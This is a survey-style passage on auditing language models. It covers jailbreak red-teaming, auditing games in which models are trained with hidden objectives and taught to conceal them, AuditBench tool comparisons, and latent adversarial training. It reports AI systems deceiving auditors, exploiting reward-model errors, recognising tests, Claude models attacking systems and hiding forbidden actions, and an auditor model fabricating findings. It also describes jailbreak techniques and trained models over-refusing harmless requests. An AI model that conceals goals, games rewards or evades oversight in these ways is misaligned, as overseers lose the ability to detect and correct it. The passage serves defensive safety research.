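The share of all possible prompts tested is not a useful measure of coverage, so testers usually divide the problem into categories. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories to test Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 against four families of automated attack. Trying every request with every family gives 31,304 combinations per model. Readers can see from this breakdown which kinds of harm and attack the testers tried, which they couldn't see from a prompt count alone.

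Models are protected much better against some kinds of harm than others, so an audit that tested only the best-defended category would make a model look much safer than it is. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. UK AISI found that models answer some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Protection also varies within a single subject. In Anthropic's first programme, the hardest of the ten questions got a useful answer in only 4 reports, and the easiest in more than 30.

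Testers can't infer a model's robustness from its general ability either. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in scores accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance.

A table of categories still falls short of statement coverage in software, because a code auditor knows how many statements a program has, while nobody knows how many kinds of attack exist. In further testing after the first bounty programme, Anthropic found two kinds that could evade its classifiers. One scatters a harmful request among harmless pieces of text for the model to reassemble, and the other makes the model disguise its reply. Someone who tested every category known in 2025 could have missed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique UK AISI announced in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks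 against the best-defended systems.

### When to stop looking

Red teamers usually stop when they run out of time or money, and their results don't show whether they have found every vulnerability. In a bounty programme, participants sent 569,000 queries to Anthropic's system of two classifiers in sequence without finding a jailbreak that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Expert red teamers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with a lot of effort and the help of automated tools.

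Statistical stopping rules can save money when testers want the failure rate on a fixed set of tests, but they can't show whether a different attack would succeed. UK AISI's optstop tool, for example, ends an evaluation once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

### Testing the product that people use

The main advantage of black-box red teaming is that each confirmed finding is an input that triggers the failure, so testers don't have to argue about whether an odd neuron or feature matters. Outside testers can also do it without access to the weights, which most leading companies keep secret.

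Black-box red teaming also tests the software around the model. One report in Anthropic's first programme initially appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming mistake that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged a reply. An auditor who examined only the weights of the model and the classifier would not have found this mistake.

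In some products, what users get depends on more than the main model's weights. Anthropic explains that when Fable 5's classifiers detect a request related to hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, although Mythos 5, the version without these safeguards, is far better at them. An audit of Fable 5's weights would overstate what an ordinary user could do with it, unless that user could get past the classifiers. Red teams try to find out whether users can do that.

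Testers need to be clear about which system they are attacking. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production filters, so they measure only one layer of protection. These tests are useful for improving the model, but their results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures for a model behind classifiers.

### Fixing an attack without knowing its cause

Red teamers can find a prompt that works without learning why it works, so a developer who blocks it may leave other routes to the same weakness open. According to the security company Penligent, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added defences, but the institute expected further red teaming to uncover similar attacks.

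Testers sometimes can't confirm that a fix works. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute broke them, but the institute couldn't check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

Better training can still make a large difference. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also retests Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds. These results are good evidence of progress against attacks like those tested, but weaker evidence about new kinds of attack.

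### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use. This is a smaller problem for jailbreaks, because a dangerous answer is dangerous whether or not the model detected the test. It matters more when a test finds nothing, especially if testers are looking for hidden behaviours. Petri is vulnerable to this problem because its auditor generates the whole scenario, including the user and the tools, and any false detail may reveal the test.

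OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol includes measurements by two outside groups. UK AISI tested whether the model would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case of unprompted sabotage. The model showed some awareness of being tested in 3.2% of the unprompted runs and in 9% of runs where sabotage was already under way. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5.

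The drop from 43% to 16% reflects only what the model wrote down. The model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and mentioned them less often, and a tester who sees only its text can't tell which.

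## Weight access against black-box tools in controlled tests

A tester with the weights can examine a model's activations as well as its text. To measure how much that helps, researchers have planted flaws in models, given auditors different tools and recorded which auditors found them. Most of these experiments concern hidden behaviours.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe a game they ran at Anthropic, which Amodei mentions in his essay. One team gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

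The objective concerned reward models. When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, a reward model, a second AI model trained to imitate human judgments, scores most of the answers. The secret team generated documents describing 52 invented errors in such models. These included giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

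The team trained Haiku on these documents and then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones it read about in a prompt. It had therefore learned, more generally, to do whatever it had read that reward models score highly. The team also trained it not to admit this.

To win, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to errors in reward models and list more than 90% of the 52 errors. The table shows the hours until a team discovered that the model had learned about these errors. The rest was easy, because the model would list all 52 when asked about the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly found them.

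| Team | Access to the model | Training data | SAEs | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights | Yes | Yes | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights, but used only prompts | Yes | No | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Prompts only | No | No | Over 14 | Over 70 | No |

Team 1's 90-minute time is weak evidence for the value of SAEs because it is the time of the fastest person in a larger group. The organisers had originally planned only one team with SAEs. One of its members, working in New York, solved the game before most of the members in California had woken up. The organisers then put that researcher in Team 1 and everyone who hadn't seen the solution in Team 2. Team 2 had the same tools and took longer than Team 3, which had no SAEs. The reported times also exclude training the SAEs, which the rules allowed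 both teams to do beforehand.

### What the SAE added

The New York researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the features active on the final full stop, starting with the strongest. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded most strongly to training documents about errors in reward models. Looking at the features active on the word "behaviors" would have revealed it much sooner.

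Those documents were too rare to find by chance. They made up 0.01% of the pretraining sample that the teams received, or about 450 of 4.5 million sequences. Marks and colleagues later discovered that semantic search, which takes much less work, would have succeeded. It uses a small language model to turn each document into a list of numbers, then ranks the documents by how close they are to a query. When the query was the New York researcher's sentence, the 20th result was one of the planted documents.

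This search doesn't use the model under audit, so it can't reveal anything hidden in that model. The SAE may simply have matched two texts that were both about misbehaving AI.

SAEs did better when the auditor started from an example of the bad behaviour. A semantic search for documents resembling a recipe with chocolate usually failed, because the planted documents don't look like recipes. But the SAE features active on such a recipe included some about reward model errors.

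The most promising result came from examining the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. Of the SAE's million features, 83 were active on that marker in more than 90% of 100 ordinary conversations, and two of those 83 concerned reward model errors. A person can read through 83 features without any theory about what is wrong. However, the researchers thought to check the marker only after noticing one of these features there, so nobody has shown that a blind auditor would check it.

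### What Team 4's failure shows

Team 3 never used its weights, so the main difference between it and Team 4 was the training data. The table therefore does not simply compare teams with weights to a team without them.

Team 3 relied on prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The team began the reply with a fake private note in which the model reminds itself not to mention something, then collected hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models or the Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when it found the planted documents by luck. It had searched for an odd name, Carlos Mendoza, which the AI that wrote the documents happened to use often.

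Marks and colleagues are confident that Team 4 could have won with prompts alone, since the model would describe the invented study to anyone who knew to ask. The team came close at times, such as when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But without the training data, it couldn't rule out that each strange habit had been trained separately. It found less than 15% of the behaviours.

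Team 4 lacked the training data as well as the weights. Its members also came from outside Anthropic and had one day instead of two for the second part of the game. Their failure shows that the model's secret was hard enough to find that the game was a real test, but one team's result can't show how often auditors without weights would fail.

Training data may also be less useful in a real audit, because it seldom describes a model's flaws directly. In this test, a few hundred training documents described exactly what was wrong with the model.

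### The same flaw in an open model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B so that other researchers could practise on it. They first tried two prompting methods that had worked on the original. Concealment training covers only what the model writes as the assistant in a chat, and both methods rely on this.

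In user sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message. On the original model, the simulated user revealed information about the reward model errors in 1.2% of attempts. In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue ordinary text, such as the start of a sentence explaining why an assistant keeps putting chocolate in recipes. That worked in 11.4% of attempts. On the rebuilt model, both rates fell almost to zero after concealment training.

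Sheshadri and colleagues used a public sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on ordinary Llama activations before the planted documents existed. Among the 20 features most active on the assistant's marker, they found one that became active when the model exploited an error, for instance by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film for no reason. The same feature was active on the planted documents.

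This suggests that an auditor may not have to train a new SAE for each suspect model, which would lower the cost of an audit. It is weaker evidence that the auditor would find the flaw. In the original Llama, the feature was active mostly on technical writing, including chemistry, so someone who didn't already know the answer could easily have passed over it. The researchers didn't run a blind game and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped in one.

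### AuditBench

*AuditBench* uses AI agents to compare many tools on the same models, because agents can start afresh as often as researchers like, whereas people know the answer after playing an auditing game once. Its 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching each behaviour (documents or conversation transcripts) and two strengths of concealment training. The stronger concealment training steers models away from confessing as well as towards evasive answers. The behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

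The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has one other tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting what the tools return, and then makes ten guesses. An AI judge counts the run as a success if any guess is right. Each of the 56 target models is tested 16 times in each set-up, for a total of 11,648 runs.

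| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, one attempt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The batch tools, which the team calls scaffolded, have a second AI model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. The agent can give that model a hint about what to try and then reads all the results. None of these tools requires the weights, but they all need some control over the raw text the model being tested receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

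User sampling was especially good at exposing the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With chat alone, the agent rarely claimed to work at Anthropic. When it had the model write batches of user messages, many of the imaginary users said they were Anthropic staff, and the agent followed up on this. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with the weaker concealment training. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

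The 58.0% for text completion is an average over very different models. On document-trained models the success rate was 86.6% with weaker concealment training and 82.6% with stronger. All four groups of models are the same size, so the average for the transcript-trained ones must have been

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%

A model trained on documents learned its behaviour from plain text, and that behaviour apparently shows up when the model writes more plain text. SVD rank truncation does about as well on these models, at 85 to 98%, but it needs the base model's weights. Transcript-trained models with stronger concealment were the hardest group, with an average success rate of 22.2%. On those models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

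### The white-box tools

Five of the tools in *AuditBench* use the model's activations. Two of them steer the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it writes. One uses an honesty direction, which the team computed by subtracting the activations for a deceptive answer from those for an honest one. The other uses the difference in activations between replies that began with a prefilled confession and replies that began with something bland. The agent sees the steered and normal answers side by side.

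The logit lens, which translated weight differences into tokens in an earlier test, can also translate activations. The team applied it at layer 50 to show which words the model rated most likely before its final prediction, and kept only the places where the two differed greatly. The SAE tool lists the features active at the same layer. The fifth tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences.

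On the easiest models, those trained on documents with weaker concealment, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same concealment, the rate stayed at about 34%. With stronger concealment, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones.

Across all four groups, these gains and losses almost exactly cancel, but honesty steering, at 22.3%, lowers the average. The other four tools must have averaged 38 or 39%, a few points better than chat alone and far below the batch tools. Activation oracles and the confession-based steering were the best of the four, while the logit lens and the SAE gave little benefit on any group.

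The SAE clearly helped on one model, which had a slant against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found the slant in 1 of 16 runs. Given SAE features about AI governance and regulation, it asked the model about AI policy and found the slant in 8. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with batched text completion.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the white-box tools. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle each returned results for the same 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't run them on a prompt of its own. The batch tools accepted hints and could produce 100 new examples each time. Team 1 won Anthropic's game by choosing a sentence and seeing which features it activated, which the *AuditBench* agent couldn't do. The SAE was also a public one for ordinary Llama, so it may have lacked features for what only the altered model had learned.

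### Why an agent can have the evidence and miss the flaw

The team also tested the tools without an agent, using an AI judge to check whether the tools' output contained evidence of the true behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't help the agent, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

Often the agent didn't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. When it used prefilling, it tended to begin the model's answer with words the model would probably have written anyway. Batch tools help because a single call replaces dozens of separate ones.

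Tools can also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its effort on those. Petri caused a similar problem. Its standard scenarios are mostly opportunities for sabotage, and agents that had read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. Half of these agents tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never considered. But Petri helped with behaviours that take several turns to appear. It raised the number of runs that caught excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but cut the number that caught a concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37.

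Confirming a suspicion is much easier than coming up with the right one, and the agent sometimes failed to recognise the answer even when it was in a tool's output. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent called it sycophancy.

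These are partly failings of a small model, and better agents may get more out of the same tools. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained the same Haiku 4.5 to audit. It scored 72.7 on their measure of audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and the improvement carried over to AuditBench's models.

When the researchers rewarded the auditor for alarming findings, it learned to fabricate them, and rewarding it for naming the planted behaviour taught it to state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and they had to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms low.

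AuditBench has no harmless models, so it can't show how often an agent would accuse one. Its agent always makes ten guesses, and a real auditor would have to check them all. Repeating the audit makes this worse. If a flaw turns up in 1 run out of 16 and the runs are independent, the chance of naming it at least once in 16 runs is

1 − (15/16)¹⁶ ≈ 0.64

but by then the auditor has up to 160 guesses to check.

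### Cost and coverage by type of flaw

At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the 25,000 tokens that the investigator agent writes cost about 13 cents. A full run costs more, because the agent also reads a lot of text and someone has to run a target with 70 billion parameters. *AuditBench* gives no prices for any of this.

The set-up costs of white-box work are harder to estimate. Public SAEs exist for some open models, and using one adds almost no cost. If a model's weights are secret, only the developer or someone it trusts can train an SAE, and the studies here don't report what that costs.

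The table shows the results for all three kinds of vulnerability. "No figure" means the studies don't report one. The success rates come from different tests with different models, so they are a guide to what each method can do, not a ranking.

| Flaw and method | Set-up | Effort per audit | Found in tests | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks: red teaming | Access to the product and a way to grade answers | From 10 minutes for one expert to 1,736 hours for a bounty programme | Universal jailbreaks in every system UK AISI tested | Kinds of attack that nobody tried |
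| Jailbreaks: SAE features | Weights and an SAE; no figure for training | No figure | Features involved in known jailbreaks | New kinds of jailbreak |
| Backdoors: testing every token | A test for the suspected behaviour | A few million replies | One-token triggers | Longer triggers, unexpected behaviours |
| Backdoors: Microsoft's scanner | Model files | No figure | 36 of 41 models with a fixed trigger | Triggers defined by meaning |
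| Backdoors: Astra inspecting the files | Model files | Up to 2 hours | 83 of 114 tampered checkpoints | The other 31 |
| Hidden behaviours: batch prompting | A second AI model to write prompts | 25,000 tokens, plus tool output | 52–58% of runs | Most behaviours learned from transcripts |
| Hidden behaviours: white-box tools | Weights; no figure for training an SAE or oracle | 25,000 tokens, plus tool output | About 35% of runs | Most behaviours under stronger concealment |
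| Hidden behaviours: prompts or SAEs, with training data | Training data, and an SAE for two of the teams | 1.5 to 31 researcher-hours | The hidden objective, by all three teams | No figure |

On this evidence, the case for weight access is strongest for backdoors and much weaker for jailbreaks.

Automation is also making red teaming more productive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. The company tested its system against the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October.

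To look for hidden behaviours with the least effort, it probably makes sense to start with batch prompting and use white-box tools only on models where prompting reveals nothing. However, the white-box tools performed worst on those same models.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

All of these scores are for flaws that researchers planted, and there are good reasons to think natural flaws would behave differently.

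Some of the differences make planted flaws too easy to find. *AuditBench* cites work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that builds up over months of varied training may not leave such a concentrated trace, so white-box tools could do even worse on it. Black-box scores may also be inflated, because text completion does best on models trained on documents describing their own behaviour. A model that learns a bad behaviour from a faulty reward has usually not been trained on such documents. For that model, the 31% for transcript-trained models may be a better guide than the 87%.

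In another respect, the planted flaws may be too hard to find. The researchers trained every model not to confess, using the same sort of questions that an auditor would ask. A natural flaw may not come with such training, so asking the model directly might work more often. On the other hand, a capable model might conceal a flaw much better than these do. Nobody knows which of the four groups in AuditBench most resembles a future model, and the team advises testing tools on all of them.

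The AuditBench team also found a flaw in its own models that it had not planted. An AI model scanned 11,060 transcripts of investigations for anything odd besides the planted behaviour. In 20.3% of them, the target model finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. Nearly all the affected models had received the stronger concealment training. The flaw came from the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the model's reply. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and reran all the experiments. In a targeted test, the worst model's rate fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

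Reading the outputs was enough to find this flaw, and reading the training data was enough to explain it. Neither step used the weights. But the flaw was obvious once somebody looked, so this case provides little evidence about how to find subtle ones.

### What developers do with the weights now

Anthropic already uses white-box tools on models it is about to release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that formed part of the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Like an SAE, it learns to compress an activation and rebuild it. But the compressed form is a piece of writing:

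activation → description in words → rebuilt activation

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method that uses two copies of the audited model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation's numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The paper explains that the method is indirect because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there are no correct descriptions to compare against.

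In the Opus 4.6 audit, the descriptions showed cases where the model had apparently recognised a test but had not written that it had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without the training data, which had been so important in the 2025 game.

The descriptions are easy to trust too much because they read like explanations. Training rewards them for helping the second copy rebuild the numbers, not directly for being true, so a description could get some details wrong and still carry enough information to recover the numbers. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed. The method is also resource-intensive, since it needs two more copies of the model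 and a round of reinforcement learning. The researchers have released trained versions for several popular open models, so outside auditors of those models don't have to train their own.

Investigators have also begun to use white-box evidence after something goes wrong. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating recent incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on finding out what prompted the model to act, which its written reasoning may not reveal. The problem extends beyond Anthropic's models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

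Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that turn activations into text. According to Lindsey, these tools are useful for monitoring but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

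## Repairing weaknesses with latent adversarial training

Developers can rarely fix a flaw in a model by editing a few weights, the way a programmer fixes a bug by editing a few lines of code. Refusal, for example, involves many components and has backup features, so editing any one of them may have little effect. Developers usually train the model on the prompts that exposed the flaw until it answers them safely.

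Fine-tuning a model on particular prompts may teach it little beyond those prompts. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) cites research that likens fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps. If dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, a new kind of prompt may bring it out again.

Adversarial training is a more thorough version of the same remedy. An automated attack searches for inputs that make the current model fail, the developer trains the model on them, and the process repeats. This takes a lot of computation for language models because the attack has to search through combinations of words. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead alters the model's activations until the model is likely to give a harmful answer, then adjusts the weights so that it refuses despite the alteration.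 The developer doesn't have to locate the flaw or find the prompt that triggers it.

### The objective

Suppose we divide a model at one of its layers. The first part, *f*, turns a prompt *x* into activations, and the second part, *g*, turns the activations into a reply. LAT adds a perturbation δ to the activations in between. Assogba and colleagues, who included LAT in their comparison of jailbreak defences, write the objective as

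min over θ, max over δ:  L(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*) − L(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *ỹ*),  with ‖δ‖ < ε

Here θ is the model's weights, *y* is a refusal, *ỹ* is a harmful answer, and ε limits the size of δ. L is the loss, which is high when the model considers a reply unlikely. If L is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, as it usually is, the whole expression reduces to

ln [P(harmful answer) / P(refusal)]

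This value is positive when the harmful answer is more likely than the refusal. The inner step adjusts δ to raise it, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower it.

Suppose a model can give only these two replies and refuses 98% of the time. The expression starts at ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ −3.9. The inner step finds a δ that raises the probability of the harmful answer to 70% and the expression to ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.8. The outer step then adjusts the weights until, with the same δ, the probability falls to 40% and the expression to about −0.4. The next round searches for a new δ that raises the probability again under the new weights.

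The limit on δ matters because an unlimited perturbation could overwrite the activations completely. The model would then have no information about the request, so training could not teach it which requests to refuse.

### One training step in detail

In Assogba and colleagues' setup, each training example has a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. As the model processes the request, the training program adds perturbations to the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. In each of 16 iterations, the program moves the perturbations in the direction that most increases the expression above. The norm of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, has to stay below 6.0.

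Once the search ends, the program holds δ fixed and changes the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. It makes four such updates before searching for a new δ. Training runs for 500 steps and changes only a LoRA adapter.

These numbers come mostly from trial and error. Casper and colleagues warn that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer, and that nobody knows a principled way to choose the perturbation size.

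A model could also do perfectly on this objective by refusing everything, so developers usually mix in harmless requests. The later version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds a second loss, computed on harmless requests without any perturbation. One form of this loss penalises the model for giving different probabilities from the ones it gave before training.

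### Unforeseen failures and chosen targets

Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures that their developers hadn't thought of, so their inner step used an untargeted attack, which makes the correct output less likely without steering the model toward a particular harmful answer. They planted eight backdoors in each test model, then trained the model further on clean data. They compared LAT with perturbing the inputs and with adding random noise to the activations.

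On an image classifier, LAT worked better than perturbing the inputs. Its gain against 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on was 68% greater, on a measure that also includes accuracy on normal images. On a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. On Llama 2 7B, LAT removed the same backdoors better than input perturbations with one set of training conversations and worse with another.

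In some runs on Llama 2, all three methods strengthened the backdoors. So a developer who trains on clean data, assuming that any hidden backdoor will fade, could strengthen it instead. The study didn't test jailbreaks.

Sheshadri and colleagues, including Casper, introduced the targeted version, whose objective includes a harmful answer, and applied it to jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning. The table shows their jailbreak results for Llama 3 8B, where LAT also perturbed the embeddings. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying. GCG and AutoPrompt are automated searches for strings that make the model comply.

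| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR attacks that succeeded | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling attacks | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt attacks | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG attacks | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot attacks combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

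Ordinary refusal training seems to have made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. LAT reduced the success rate of every attack, but it also slightly reduced the model's knowledge. The comparison between columns is more reliable than the percentages, which depend on the grader. With a different automatic grader, the original model's failure rate under PAIR was 54% instead of 8.9%.

An untargeted version worked about as well against most of these attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG. So directing the inner step toward a harmful answer helps, at least when the developer knows what harm to expect.

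On Llama 2 7B, LAT needed far less computation than R2D2, which runs GCG during training to find new attack strings. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, and LAT needed nine times as many, a difference of more than 700-fold. The difference in GPU hours was smaller, about 36-fold, because hardware can run many passes at once. LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

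### Removing backdoors and knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five models that another team had backdoored to give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared. They repaired the models without using the keywords, then had a reward model score replies to prompts that contained them, with higher scores for safer replies. One model scored −12.9 before repair, −8.7 after training to prefer harmless answers, and 2.7 when LAT was added to that training. Another rose from −4.6 to only about zero with LAT.

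This is useful to an auditor who suspects a backdoor but can't recover its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest that LAT solves the problem of sleeper agents, the models that Microsoft's scanner looks for. That claim is too strong, because the planted behaviour was answering harmful requests, and the training data contained the same general kind of harm. If a backdoor made a model write insecure code, a developer who didn't suspect this would have no reason to include such code in the training data.

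Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model rather than teach the model to withhold it. Sheshadri and colleagues started with a model that scored 62.5% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. A standard unlearning method lowered the score to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it further to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

However, the knowledge was easy to recover. The team retrained the models on two examples of the forgotten material, repeated up to 20 times, and the score rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across the methods they tested, this retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it was evidently still in the weights.

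### Covering more kinds of attack

Later work has tried to widen the range of inputs that LAT covers. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that a hardened model may refuse an elaborate attack string but answer the same request when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to the training prompts, because perturbations cover only inputs close to each prompt, and a few hundred prompts leave out most of the ways people write.

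Their method, distributional adversarial training or DAT, starts from a harmful answer and generates prompts that could lead to it. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order and can therefore work backwards from an answer to a question. The team generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 most effective for each, and trained on those 1,600 with perturbations to the embeddings. They also proved a bound:

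difference between true risk and training risk ≤ 2*M*ε

Here *M* is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the generated prompts differ from the real prompts that lead to harmful answers. This ε is unrelated to the limit on δ. The bound explains why better prompt generators should help, but it gives no guarantee in practice because nobody can measure ε for the attacks people will invent.

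Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, vary the harmful behaviour instead of the prompts. If every perturbation aims at the same sort of direct answer, the model may not learn to resist an attack that makes it role-play or write code. Their inner step therefore has no target answer. It optimises 64 directions at once, adding each one to the activations at layer 10 and measuring the average shift it causes at layer 20. It puts the 64 shifts side by side in a matrix *C* and maximises

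‖*C*‖* = σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …

where the σ's are the singular values of *C*. This sum is large when the shifts are both strong and different from one another. Suppose there are only two shifts, each of length 5. If they point the same way, the singular values are about 7.1 and 0, and the sum is 7.1. If they are at right angles, the singular values are 5 and 5, and the sum is 10. In the experiments, different directions did lead to different behaviours, such as role-play, code and answers in other languages. The outer step then trained the model to refuse under all of them.

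Chen and colleagues compared their own training method with four from earlier work, using three open models and seven kinds of attack. The table shows two of those four. The harm scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The CodeChameleon attack disguises the request as a programming task.

| Model and training | Average harm score, seven attacks | Harm score, CodeChameleon | Borderline harmless requests refused | Academic tests |
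|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| DAT | 8.7 | 19.4 | 15.4% | 75.8% |
| Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| DAT | 6.3 | 19.0 | 27.4% | 63.0% |
| Target-free LAT | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
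| Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| DAT | 10.9 | 21.4 | 3.3% | 57.3% |
| Target-free LAT | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

All three methods had only a small effect on academic test scores. Their main drawback was that the trained models refused borderline but harmless requests more often than the original model did. If 1% of a million daily requests were like these, targeted LAT would add about 2,800 wrong refusals a day for Llama 3, and target-free LAT would add about 950.

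Target-free LAT may cause more wrong refusals than Chen and colleagues measured. They trained the model on borderline requests from OR-Bench and tested it on separate prompts from the same benchmark, so it had already been trained on that style of question.

The improvement seems to come from the variety of directions, not just their number. Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions out of 512 made the model about as robust as training with all 512. Finding a set of 64 directions takes about 0.8 seconds, roughly as long as targeted LAT takes to find one perturbation, but it needs about 64 times as much memory for activations.

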